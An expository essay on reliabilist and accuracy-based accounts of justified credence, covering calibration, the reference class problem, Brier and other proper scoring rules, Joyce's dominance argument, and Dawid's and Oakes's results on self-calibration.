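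Dunn compares three processes for spotting birds. The first detects a blue patch in a tree and produces a confidence of 0.95 that there is a blue jay. Few other things in trees are blue, so it is right 95 percent of the time. The second detects a red patch and produces a confidence of 0.7 that there is a cardinal. Berries are also red, so there is a cardinal 70 percent of the time. The third detects the same blue patches as the first but produces a confidence of only 0.6 that there is a blue jay.

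| Process | Strength | Hit rate | Average squared distance from truth | Squared gap between strength and hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Cardinal | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Timid blue jay | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.1225 |

Lower scores are better in the last two columns. The cardinal process is 0.3 away from the truth when there is a cardinal and 0.7 away when there isn't, so its average squared distance is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. By this measure it is worse than the timid blue jay process.

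Dunn thinks this is the wrong way round, because 0.7 is the best credence to have given only a red patch, while 0.6 is far too low given a blue one. Measuring average distance from the truth penalises the cardinal process for the berries on the trees, which are not a fault in the process. On this measure, a process that produces middling credences could never be as reliable as the best process that produces high ones. Yet a witness may be fully justified in being exactly 60 percent confident that an attacker had brown hair.

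One could reply that some surroundings are bad places to form beliefs, as a wood full of red berries is for beliefs about cardinals. This is plausible for full beliefs, which can only be true more or less often. Dunn answers that a credence can also adjust to its surroundings by being higher or lower. Where the signs are poor, a good process gives a lower credence, and it is hard to see why that credence should be less justified.

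He therefore measures reliability by the squared gap in the last column, averaged over all the credences a process gives. He also counts the credences it would give in similar circumstances, because a good record can be luck. Suppose that each day a professor lies to the first student who asks him a question, tells the truth to the second, and keeps alternating. If Jane always happens to be an even-numbered visitor, everything she has learned from him is true, but asking him is not a reliable way to find things out.

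This helps with a worry that led Alvin Goldman, the best-known defender of reliability theories of justification, to reject calibration in 1986. A person can be calibrated by holding every belief at the same strength, provided that strength matches the share of their beliefs that are true. Dunn replies that if that share is an accident, the match will disappear as the person gains new opinions and drops old ones.

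### The evidence behind the number

Two processes can both be calibrated even if one uses far more of the available evidence than the other. Dunn describes 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 of whom have a broken finger. One process uses only the swelling and assigns every patient a confidence of 0.7 that the finger is broken. The other also uses the patient's level of pain. It assigns 0.9 to the 50 patients in severe pain, of whom 45 have a broken finger, and 0.5 to the 50 in little pain, of whom 25 do. If these proportions are not accidental, Dunn counts the two processes as equally reliable. He grants that a doctor who could use either would be better justified in using the second, but attributes this to something other than reliability.

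The philosopher Weng Hong Tang argues in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that calibration isn't enough for justification. If it rains on a fifth of days, a forecaster who says 20 percent every morning is calibrated even if she never looks at the latest weather data. But if she ignores strong evidence of rain, her credence of 20 percent no longer seems justified. Tang attributes the problem to the neglect of evidence, and his account includes the evidence on which a credence is based.

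He asks credences to match how often claims are true given the believer's evidence, not simply the objective probability of each proposition. Suppose Jack says something he knows to be true 60 percent of the time and something he knows to be false the rest of the time. The objective probability of each thing he has said may already be 1 or 0. A listener who knows only Jack's habit still seems justified in giving each claim a credence of 0.6, because the listener's only evidence about it is that Jack made it.

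Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, sets out the resulting account. A credence of x in a proposition X, resting on evidence g, is justified if

P(X | the agent has g) ≈ x,

and if this remains so for any fuller evidence the agent has. P is roughly the frequency with which propositions like X would be true in cases like this one, so this is still a hit-rate view. The second condition deals with someone who draws ball 73 from an urn in which half the balls are white. She sees that it is white, but considers only its number and gives 0.5 to its being white. Half the balls are white, so 0.5 fits the evidence she used. It doesn't fit what she saw.

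Pettigrew objects to that condition. Two people each give 0.5 to a fair die having landed on an even number. One learns that the number is less than 4 and, separately, that it is greater than 1. The other learns at once that it is 2 or 3. They end up with the same information, which makes the probability of an even number 1/2. But the first person's credence fails the condition, because the probability given only "less than 4" is 1/3. Pettigrew proposes two separate tests, whether a credence fits the evidence it rests on and whether it fits all the evidence the agent has. The person with ball 73 passes only the first. Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, objects instead that Tang's account doesn't properly explain how one credence can be more justified than another.

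Pettigrew shows that Dunn's account and Tang's pick out the same credences when processes are defined by the evidence they start from. He thinks neither explains why anyone should care about matching a credence to the hit rate rather than to some other quantity, such as the share of people with the same evidence who have any opinion on the matter.

Pettigrew values matching the hit rate because it brings credences as close to the truth, on average, as the evidence allows. The cardinal process scores 0.21 at a strength of 0.7, and would score 0.22 at either 0.6 or 0.8. Under every proper score, the best strength is the hit rate. Dunn's complaint was about comparing cardinals with blue jays, but Pettigrew compares a credence only with other credences in the same proposition on the same evidence. By that standard the cardinal process does as well as possible and the timid blue jay process does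 not, which is the ranking Dunn wanted.

### Which beliefs are "such beliefs"?

The main objection to all these accounts is that a belief belongs to many groups with different hit rates. The agent with 1,000 beliefs had 300 at a strength of 0.95, of which 240 were true. Suppose it learned 100 of these from maps, of which 95 are true, and 200 from hearsay, of which 145 are true. Its belief that the Danube flows through Belgrade, which came from a map, then belongs to both the map group, with a hit rate of 95 percent, and the full group of 300, with a hit rate of 80 percent. Philosophers call the group whose hit rate is used a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

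Van Fraassen gives an example in which two correct frequencies lead to inconsistent probabilities. Someone in Toronto wants to know whether there will be any precipitation today. He consults an almanac, finds that about one day in five has some, and answers 1/5. Then he wonders about snow, looks out of the window, sees a cold, overcast December day, and answers 1/3. Both numbers may be right for their reference classes, but he now thinks snow is more likely than precipitation, even though snow is a kind of precipitation.

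Many philosophers have tried to solve the problem with rules for choosing the right class. Van Fraassen declines to give any, and argues that nobody should expect them, since nobody expects Ramsey or de Finetti to supply rules for choosing bets. Rationality sets limits and leaves room for personal choice within them. His theorem sets one such limit, which excludes the Toronto answers because no collection of days can contain more snowy days than days with precipitation.

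That limit doesn't determine which answer he should change. He could remove the conflict by raising his answer for precipitation to 1/3 or by lowering his answer for snow to 1/5. It seems obvious that he should raise the precipitation answer, because he has now seen the sky. Unlike van Fraassen's theorem, Tang's appeal to the fullest evidence explains why.

Anyone who tests a set of beliefs faces the same choice. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a forecaster answers three questions on each of 100 days and gives the same three numbers every day.

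| Question | Strength | True | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | 0.3 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Will it rain or snow? | 0.5 | 50 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Will it rain, snow or hail? | 0.3 | 60 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both questions answered at 0.3 | 0.3 | 60 of 200 | 0.3 |

If the tester groups the 300 answers only by the probability given, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Yet it never rained, and the forecaster thought "rain, snow or hail" less likely than "rain or snow", which it cannot be. Van Fraassen therefore also groups answers by what they are about. Adding many well-calibrated answers can also hide mistakes. A person who gives 1/6 to rain and 1/6 to no rain has made a bad error, but it would barely show if the tester added her answers about a thousand rolls of a fair die, each giving a probability of 1/6 to a one.

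Grouping beliefs more finely exposes these errors, but the groups can become too small. If a tester also separates answers by month, hour and place, each group will end up with one belief. The share of true beliefs in each group is then either 0% or 100%, so no belief short of certainty can pass the test.

Dunn's approach runs into the difficulty when it has to say which process produced a belief. Someone who sees a red cloth on her desk and becomes confident that it is there may be following a rule that trusts her eyes in any light, or one that would have made her less confident in bad light. The second rule is better calibrated, but a single belief doesn't reveal which she used. Pettigrew borrows the philosopher Juan Comesaña's solution, which defines the process by the evidence the belief is actually based on. Any theory of justification already needs the notion of what a belief is based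 on, to distinguish someone who expects sun because nine in ten days like this one have been followed by sun from someone who expects it because he likes the sun.

This narrows the choice considerably, but someone still has to decide which cases count as having the same evidence. People often can't say what their judgment is based on. Van Fraassen mentions experts who sort chicks by sex but can't explain how they do it. In a 1928 note, Ramsey lists further difficulties. A habit may come from one misleading experience, in which case he would look at the wider habit of forming such habits. A card game may also be played so rarely that a particular combination has hardly ever come up, so the actual proportion means little.

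Ramsey admits that it is vague how wide a stretch of space and time "yellow toadstools" should cover, and his best reply is to compare this, in passing, with the vagueness in the density of a gas at a point. A gas is made of separate molecules, so a tiny volume might contain one or none, while a huge volume would mix dense regions with thin ones. Between these extremes, the density hardly changes with the size of the volume, so physicists can use it without trouble. Likewise, if nine in ten yellow toadstools are unwholesome in this wood, in the county and in the country, it doesn't matter much which group someone counts. But if the figure is nine in ten in the wood and four in ten in the county, a person who knows only that the toadstool is yellow has no single hit rate to match.

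In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) makes the related complaint that Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew all allow an agent's credences to break the laws of probability even when each one is fully justified. The man in Toronto is an example of how this could happen, since each of his answers fits the evidence he used for it. Beddor's own proposal concerns the credences an agent has before it gets any evidence. He takes the possible situations that are relevantly similar to the agent's own and measures a credence's average accuracy across them. The best credence in a proposition is then the share of those situations in which it is true. All the shares come from one set of situations, so the best credences must together obey the laws of probability. For example, the best credence in snow can't be higher than the best credence in precipitation, because every situation with snow also has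 precipitation.

Few people could work out what share of such beliefs are true, and Beddor suggests that a credence need only be as reliable as the agent is able to make it. An agent with incoherent credences may therefore still be justified, though short of the ideal. He leaves open whether reliability should be measured across situations close to the actual one or across those in which conditions are normal. A person whom a demon has always deceived would do badly by the first standard and well by the second, so the problem of choosing a reference class remains, now as a choice among possible worlds.

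### Calibrated but far from the truth

Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, argues that calibration doesn't measure how accurate credences are, a further objection that would stand even if everyone agreed on the groups. His example has four propositions, two true and two false, and three people with opinions about them, here called Alma, Bert and Cleo.

| | Alma | Bert | Cleo |
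|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 (true) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Proposition 2 (true) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Proposition 3 (false) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Proposition 4 (false) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average squared gap between strength and hit rate | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.13 |

Alma is perfectly calibrated and Bert isn't, although each of Bert's credences is closer to the truth than Alma's. Cleo's case is worse, because she can guarantee perfect calibration by ignoring her evidence. She has strong evidence for the first two of four propositions, and then learns that exactly two of the four are true, but not which. The sensible response is to stay confident of the first two and lower the others nearly to zero, but she is certain to be perfectly calibrated if she sets all four credences to 0.5.

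Joyce also objects to the assumptions behind van Fraassen's and Shimony's theorems. Van Fraassen has to assume that any proposition could belong to a large family of similar but independent ones, all with the same credence. This is natural for rainy days but much less so for a unique event, and Joyce sees no reason why rational credences must meet this condition.

A defender of calibration can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that Joyce begs the question by assuming that credences should be as close as possible to the truth. An example there gives the reply some support. Suppose a coin lands heads on the first of 1,000 tosses and tails on all the others. A credence of 0.001 in heads on the first toss is calibrated, but a credence of 0.993 is closer to the truth. If a person knew only that one of the thousand tosses landed heads, 0.001 would surely be the better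 credence. The reply doesn't defend calibration in Cleo's case, however, because she has evidence that distinguishes the propositions and improves her score by ignoring it.

Dunn's reply is to claim less for calibration. It measures reliability, and a belief can be reliable without being of much use. He accepts that a person who gives 0.5 to every proposition and to its negation is perfectly reliable. He compares her to someone who sees a tiger running towards him and believes only that either there is a tiger running towards him or there isn't. Similarly, a burglar alarm that gives 0.6 on hearing a sound, and is right 60 percent of the time, is slightly more reliable in his sense than one that gives 0.96 on seeing a shadow and is right 95 percent of the time. Most people would buy the second because it discriminates better. (The Brier score rewards both qualities.)

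Pettigrew agrees with Joyce that being calibrated over a set of beliefs has no value in itself, partly because it is easy to achieve. He can still use the hit rate as the standard for each credence, because he fixes the evidence first. Suppose nine in ten propositions with evidence as strong as Cleo's for the first two are true. Then 0.9 was the right credence for her to have in those two, and learning that exactly two of the four are true gives her no reason to drop to 0.5. Joyce's example refutes the idea that an agent should aim for a good calibration score by any available means, but not the narrower claim that 0.9 is the right strength when nine in ten beliefs resting on the same evidence are true and the agent has ignored nothing relevant.

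## Belief strength as an estimate judged by its distance from the truth

Pettigrew argues that matching the hit rate is worthwhile because it brings belief strengths closer to the truth. If so, closeness to the truth can serve as the standard by itself. On this view, a belief strength is an estimate of a proposition's truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false, and the closer the estimate is to that value, the better. This standard applies to a single belief, so nobody has to choose a reference class first.

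Joyce explains the idea using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. Someone who guesses how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats is trying to name the exact number. A guess of two is wrong if he gets three, and just as wrong if he gets ten. Someone who estimates the number is only trying to get close, so 3.27 can be a good estimate even though nobody gets 3.27 hits. Joyce treats full beliefs as guesses and credences as estimates. A credence of 1/4 that the top card of a shuffled deck is a spade is bound to miss the truth value, but it is a sensible way to avoid missing by a lot.

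### Two ways to measure a miss

The linear score is the plain distance between strength and truth value. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the square of that distance. For a strength r and a truth value v,

linear score = |v − r|

Brier score = (v − r)².

The score of a set of beliefs is the average of its members' scores, and lower is better. A belief held at 0.7 has a linear score of 0.3 and a Brier score of 0.09 if it is true. If it is false, its linear score is 0.7 and its Brier score is 0.49.

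Squaring looks like a technicality, but it changes which number an agent should want to report. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in rain and can report any number r. By its own lights, there is a 0.7 chance that the report will miss by 1 − r and a 0.3 chance that it will miss by r. Its expected scores are

linear: 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r

Brier: 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)².

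| Report | Expected linear score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 and lower scores are better. Its expected linear score keeps falling as its report rises, so it expects the best score if it claims certainty. Its expected Brier score is lowest when it reports 0.7. A scoring rule is proper if an agent always expects to do best by reporting its real credence, which is true of the Brier score but not the linear score.

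The linear score has another problem besides encouraging dishonest reports. If it were the right measure of accuracy, a person with a credence of 0.7 would have to regard certainty as more accurate than her own credence. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, Joyce compares her position to believing "X, but I don't believe X".

The square is the only power of the distance that gives a proper score. With a power of 1.5, a person whose credence is 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.84, and with a power of 3, by reporting about 0.60. Other kinds of formula also work. The logarithmic score for a reported credence r is −ln(r) if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − r) if it is false. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the squared distance does.

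Two proper scores can rank the same people's accuracy differently. Suppose two propositions are both true. One person gives 0.3 to each, and another gives 1 to the first and 0.02 to the second. The second person has a slightly better Brier score (0.48 against 0.49) but a much worse logarithmic score (1.96 against 1.20).

### Joyce's dominance argument

Squared distance also provides an argument for coherence that doesn't depend on money. In an example from Joyce, a person gives 0.6 to a proposition X and 0.2 to its negation. These are incoherent because they add up to 0.8 instead of 1. The coherent pair 0.7 and 0.3 has a smaller squared distance from the truth whether X is true or false.

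| Credences in X and not-X | Brier score if X is true | Brier score if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 | (0.4² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.10 | (0.6² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | (0.3² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.09 | (0.7² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.49 |

The second pair dominates the first, meaning it is better whether or not X is true. The person can work this out without knowing anything about X. The agent who gave 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, and lost 20 cents to a bookmaker, is in the same position. Its Brier score is 0.26 whether or not it rains, and giving 0.5 to each would have scored 0.25.

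If the credences in X and not-X don't add up to 1, some other pair is closer to the truth whether or not X is true. Each pair is a point in a square, with the credence in X on the horizontal axis and the credence in not-X on the vertical axis. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving from any point off that line to the nearest point on it leads closer to both corners. If the two credences add up to 1 + e, this move takes e/2 off each of them and lowers the Brier score by e²/4. A point already on the line can't be improved in this way, because any move closer to one corner leads away from the other.

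The mathematics comes from de Finetti. He and Savage imagined a miser who receives a dollar for naming some numbers and then pays back a penalty based on the squared misses, so naming 0.6 and 0.2 costs him a cent more than necessary. Joyce wanted to remove the money because critics of the Dutch book argument had complained that losing money has no bearing on whether a person's beliefs are true. In his version the penalty is inaccuracy itself. Joyce therefore has to show that his score measures distance from the truth, since a person who cares only about the truth would otherwise have no reason to care about it. De Finetti didn't have to show this, because a miser cares about any penalty in dollars.

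Coherent credences can be inaccurate even though they are not dominated. For example, credences of 0.01 in X and 0.99 in not-X are coherent, but if X is true, their Brier score is 0.98, which is worse than the 0.10 for incoherent credences of 0.6 in X and 0.2 in not-X.

### Which scores measure accuracy?

The linear score has defenders, including the philosopher Patrick Maher, who argued that plain distance is the natural measure and pointed out that teachers in effect use it when they average a student's marks. Joyce replies with the example of a fair die. Someone who gives 1/6 to each of the six faces misses by 5/6 once and by 1/6 five times, for an average of about 0.28. Someone who gives 0 to every face misses by 1 once and by 0 five times, for an average of about 0.17. On the linear score, the person who is certain that no face will come up is therefore closer to the truth however the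 die lands. The Brier score reverses the order, with about 0.14 for the first person and 0.17 for the second.

This is a strong reason to reject the linear score. But a critic could object that it nearly assumes the conclusion, since the dominance argument was supposed to show why credences like the first person's are better. Several philosophers have therefore looked for independent conditions that a measure of accuracy must meet.

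One of the six conditions in Joyce's original proof is that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. He reasoned that if a change of opinion doesn't improve accuracy, going twice as far in the same direction shouldn't either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, Maher replied that this reasoning shows only that the halfway set is no less accurate than the other two. With that weaker condition, Joyce's theorem is false.

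Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew derived the Brier score from conditions that include measuring inaccuracy by straight-line distance. With city-block distance, which adds up the gaps between each belief strength and the truth, the same reasoning leads to the linear score instead.

Williams and Pettigrew start instead from Ramsey's remark about toadstools. They require that, when a person must give every proposition in a set the same credence, the most accurate credence is the proportion of the propositions that are true. If two of three propositions are true, that is 2/3. The Brier score meets this condition. The linear score doesn't, because it assigns an inaccuracy of 1/3 to a credence of 1 in all three propositions, but 4/9 to a credence of 2/3. The scores that satisfy this condition and two further technical assumptions are exactly the proper scores that are continuous and add up over propositions.

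This argument uses calibration as a premise, which not everyone will accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a doubt about an earlier argument by Pettigrew that also relied on calibration. If someone gives 1/3 to heads on each of three coin tosses, it seems good if one of them lands heads. Suppose they instead give 1/3 to each of three unrelated claims, that Djibouti is the capital of Ghana, that Serena Williams is a badminton player and that Doris Lessing wrote *The Golden Notebook*. It is much less clear why they should do best if exactly one is true.

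In his later paper, Joyce concedes that some of his original conditions were not well justified, and he adopts weaker ones. He argues that under any reasonable score, no other set of credences should dominate a coherent one, because any coherent set could be the right response to knowing the objective chances. For example, someone who knows only that a die is fair should give each face a credence of 1/6. Assuming also that the score is continuous and that moving closer to the truth always improves it, he proves that every incoherent set is dominated by some coherent one, at least for possibilities of which exactly one must be true. Hájek objects that propositions about the chances themselves may have no objective chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the same may be true of ethical and mathematical propositions.

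Anyone who accepts proper scores can give a shorter argument for coherence. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) prove a theorem linking coherence to not being dominated under any proper score. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane work out when other proper scores can replace the squared score in de Finetti's argument.

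Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, thinks it is circular to use scoring rules to show that belief strengths must be probabilities. He holds that this conclusion is contingent, so any premises that entail it must be at least as strong. But that is true of any valid argument, and it matters more whether someone who doubted the conclusion could still find the premises plausible. The die example suggests that they could, since someone who doesn't yet accept all the laws of probability can easily see what is wrong with being certain that no face will come up.

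The philosopher Ben Levinstein, building on results by Schervish, arrives at proper scores in a more practical way. He judges a credence by how well it guides decisions, averaged over the decisions a person might face. Suppose someone offers you a ticket that pays $1 if a proposition is true, at a price c picked at random between $0 and $1. You buy it whenever c is below your credence r. If the proposition is true, you miss a gain of 1 − c whenever c is above r, for an average loss of (1 − r)²/2. If it is false, you lose c whenever c is below r, for an average loss of r²/2. Both losses are half the Brier score.

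If some prices are more likely than others, the same calculation gives different proper scores. A person who mostly decides about small risks could reasonably use a different score from someone who mostly bets on close contests. This explains well why proper scores are useful, but it brings back the practical stakes that Joyce wanted to keep out.

None of these scores measures how close a false proposition is to the truth, either. The flag of Suriname has one star. Suppose one person is certain that it has two, and another gives 0.5 to two and 0.5 to three. Averaged over the answers one, two and three, the first person's Brier score is 0.67 and the second's is 0.5, which is better, although the philosopher Graham Oddie would say that the first is nearer the truth. Joyce discusses a similar worry about Kepler, whose elliptical orbits were not quite right but were better than Copernicus's circles.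 He replies that a nearly correct falsehood tends to bring more true beliefs with it. In the flag example, the person who is certain of two stars is also certain, correctly, that there are fewer than three, while the other gives this only 0.5.

### The two parts of the Brier score

Calibration turns out to be one part of the Brier score. Take all the beliefs held at strength p, and let h be their hit rate. A share h of them are true and miss by 1 − p, while the rest are false and miss by p. Their average squared distance from the truth is

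h(1 − p)² + (1 − h)p² = (p − h)² + h(1 − h).

This is the same algebra as for the agent with a credence of 0.7, with the hit rate in place of the credence. The first term is the squared gap between strength and hit rate. The second doesn't contain p at all. It measures how mixed the group is, from 0 if the beliefs are all true or all false to 0.25 if half are true. Averaging over all the groups, weighted by their size, gives

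Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as sorting days into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. The calibration score measures how far the labels are from the hit rates, and the refinement score measures how much outcomes vary within each bin.

| Strength (p) | Share of beliefs | Hit rate (h) | (p − h)² | h(1 − h) | Brier score |
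|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.0225 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.00975 | 0.207 | 0.21675 |

Overconfidence accounts for less than 5 percent of the agent's Brier score, but that is enough to make the score slightly worse than that of an agent that holds the same 1,000 beliefs all at 0.69. The second agent's strengths don't distinguish any belief from any other, but its calibration score is 0, so its Brier score equals its refinement score, 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.2139. Sorting the beliefs into three groups improved the first agent's score by 0.0069, but assigning those groups the wrong strengths worsened it by 0.00975.

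Bad labels are easy to correct afterwards. If someone replaces 0.8 with 0.7 and 0.95 with 0.8, the calibration score drops to 0, the groups stay the same and the Brier score falls to 0.207. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster's numbers can also be improved as the days go by, by replacing each forecast with the share of rainy days among earlier days with the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration score, whatever the weather does.

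### Rain every other day

Foster and Hart use an example to show how little we can learn from calibration. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster gives a 100 percent chance of rain on odd days and 0 percent on even days, another says 50 percent every day, and a third says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on even days.

| Forecast on odd and even days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
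|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

As in Dawid's similar example, the second forecaster, who always says 50 percent, is as well calibrated over any even number of days as the one who is never wrong. Only the third forecaster is poorly calibrated, but she has noticed the pattern, and her Brier score is a quarter of the second forecaster's. Anyone who looks at her record can turn her numbers into perfect forecasts, which is impossible with the second forecaster's numbers because they are the same on wet and dry days.

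Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone, because it also reflects how well a forecaster sorts days by their chance of rain, which takes knowledge of the weather. For example, if rain usually lasts exactly two days, a forecaster who knows this can separate days that follow the first wet day from days that follow the second. If the first group is wet 90 percent of the time and the second is dry 90 percent of the time, the refinement score for those days is only 0.09.

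The weather also limits how well any forecaster can score. If rain each day is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, a forecaster's refinement score will stay near 0.25 however skilled she is. For the same reason, Dunn objected to judging a bird-spotter's reliability by distance from the truth when the trees are full of red berries. Brier scores therefore compare two forecasters fairly only if both forecast the same events.

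A good refinement score isn't enough either. A person who gives 0 to every truth and 1 to every falsehood sorts them perfectly, with a refinement score of 0, but has the worst possible calibration score and Brier score, both 1.

### Calibration and misreporting

Teddy Seidenfeld argued in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) that calibration over a finite run is not a proper score. A forecaster who wants a good calibration record can have a reason to announce numbers she doesn't believe.

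Suppose a forecaster has said 80 percent on nine days, and it rained on seven of them. On the tenth and last day she is certain that it will rain. If she says 100 percent, her record at 80 percent stays at seven out of nine. If she says 80 percent and it rains, that record becomes eight out of ten, which is perfect calibration.

She can also improve her expected calibration score before seeing any results. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in rain in one city and 0.8 in another, and thinks the two are independent. If she reports both honestly, each number forms a group of one, and her expected calibration score is (0.24 + 0.16)/2 = 0.20. If she says 0.7 for both, they form a single group of two, and her expected score is (0.24 + 0.16)/4 = 0.10. Hiding her opinion about which city is more likely to have rain halves her expected calibration score, but raises her expected Brier score from 0.20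 to 0.21.

Seidenfeld's forecaster in Chicago hides what she knows about each day's weather by always giving a 20 percent chance of rain. It rains on about 20 percent of days, so she is very well calibrated. Her expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while real forecasters, who gave different numbers on different days, scored about 0.13 (lower is better). A test of calibration alone would not measure the real forecasters' ability to tell which days were more likely to be wet.

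Calibration still matters on this view, because any gap between strength and hit rate adds to the distance from the truth. It is the part of accuracy that an agent can improve using a record of past hit rates. But it doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about tomorrow's weather, since some methods guarantee calibration even to a forecaster who knows nothing about it. The agent with 1,000 beliefs can lower its Brier score from about 0.217 to 0.207 by adjusting each strength to match its hit rate. To lower it further, the agent would have to separate beliefs that it now holds at the same strength. For example, among its strongest beliefs, the 100 that came from maps have a hit rate of 0.95, and the 200 that came from hearsay have a hit rate of 0.725. Holding each group at its own hit rate would lower the score to about 0.204, but the agent would have to know which beliefs came from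 maps.

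## Whether an agent should correct its confidence by its own record

Replacing each belief strength with its past hit rate improves the score of beliefs that someone has already checked. It is less clear that an agent should treat its next belief in the same way. Suppose an agent has held 100 beliefs at 0.9, only 70 of them were true, and it now arrives at 0.9 for a new proposition. If the agent is coherent and already knew its results when it arrived at 0.9, lowering the number to 0.7 to match this record would make it incoherent.

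### What a coherent forecaster must expect

Dawid proved this in 1982. His forecaster states each evening the chance of rain the next day, and she knows how all her earlier forecasts turned out. She starts with a single probability distribution, Π, over everything she might ever observe. Each forecast is the probability of rain under Π, conditional on all she has learned by that evening.

A tester then selects some of the days. The decision to include a day can depend on anything known the evening before, such as the forecast itself, but not on whether it rains. Among the days selected up to day k, let p_k be the share that were wet and π_k the average forecast. Dawid's theorem is that, if the tester never stops selecting days,

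Π(p_k − π_k → 0 as k → ∞) = 1.

The forecaster is certain that the share of wet days will match her average forecast in the long run. If the tester selects only the days on which she says about 0.9, she is certain that about 90 percent of them will be wet. The same is true of every other number she uses often enough, so she is certain that she will be calibrated.

The proof treats her errors like winnings in a fair game. Each day, she expects the difference between the result (1 or 0) and her forecast to be zero on average, whatever has happened before. Just as a gambler can't expect to profit from fair bets by choosing which rounds to play, the tester can't expect to bias her errors in one direction by choosing which days to count. As the number of counted days grows, her average error approaches zero.

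Suppose she has said 0.9 on 100 days and it rained on only 70 of them. She knew the earlier results each time, so coherence commits her to treating these days as independent, each with a 0.9 chance of rain. By her own probabilities, the chance of 70 or fewer wet days was about one in 40 million. If she still gives rain a probability of 0.9 tomorrow, she has to attribute the whole record to bad luck.

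A coherent forecaster can still learn from her results. She might begin by thinking that a west wind nearly always brings rain, find that it often doesn't, and start giving such days 0.7. But she makes this adjustment before she announces her forecast. If she announces 0.9, she has already taken her record into account, so she can't use it again to lower the forecast to 0.7. This rules out a reply Dawid considers, that 0.9 is her probability before she takes the record into account and 0.7 is her probability afterwards.

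Correcting confidence by one's own record can succeed for someone who answers a batch of questions without learning the results as she goes. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, consider answers that the agent regards as exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to her. Without feedback, she expects to be calibrated on them only if she also thinks they are independent. A quiz contestant may well not think so, because if she suspects that her general knowledge is worse than it feels, one wrong answer is a reason to doubt the others. She can have 0.9 confidence in each of 100 answers, learn that 70 were right, and coherently have about 0.7 confidence in the next one.

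### A world that defeats the forecaster

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent distribution could use its record so well that it would end up calibrated whatever happened. Oakes, in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, settled the matter in 1985 by describing, for any coherent forecaster, a world in which she fails. In this world the chance of rain depends on her forecast. If she says x, the chance is

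f(x) = x + 1/2 when x is at most 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x when x is above 1/2.

No number x equals f(x), the frequency of rain on days when she says x, so she is miscalibrated whatever she says. When she says 0.9, it rains on 10 percent of days. If she corrects to 0.1, it rains on 60 percent. If she then corrects to 0.6, it rains on 40 percent, and when she corrects to 0.4, it rains on 90 percent, so the next correction returns her to 0.9.

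Real weather doesn't react to forecasts, and Dawid describes cases in which the forecaster's certainty that she will be calibrated is justified. If the weather follows one of the models she took seriously at the start, her forecasts will normally approach the true chances as the data come in. But her certainty doesn't depend on the weather following such a model. She gives probability zero to the world Oakes constructed, and would still do so if she were in it.

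### Relabelling every credence at once

A correction that turns every 0.9 into 0.7 has a further problem, even for an agent who gets no feedback. In *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, Kadane and Fischhoff (2013) prove that no relabelling of this kind, applied to everything the agent has a credence in, can turn one coherent set of credences into a different coherent set. They credit Kadane and Lichtenstein with a preliminary version of the result.

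Suppose an agent is about to draw one of ten numbered balls. It gives each ball a probability of 0.1, and so gives "not ball 10" a probability of 0.9. If it relabels 0.9 as 0.7, it must raise "ball 10" from 0.1 to 0.3 so that the two still add up to 1. But every other ball also had 0.1, so the same change applies to all ten, and their probabilities now add up to 3 instead of 1.

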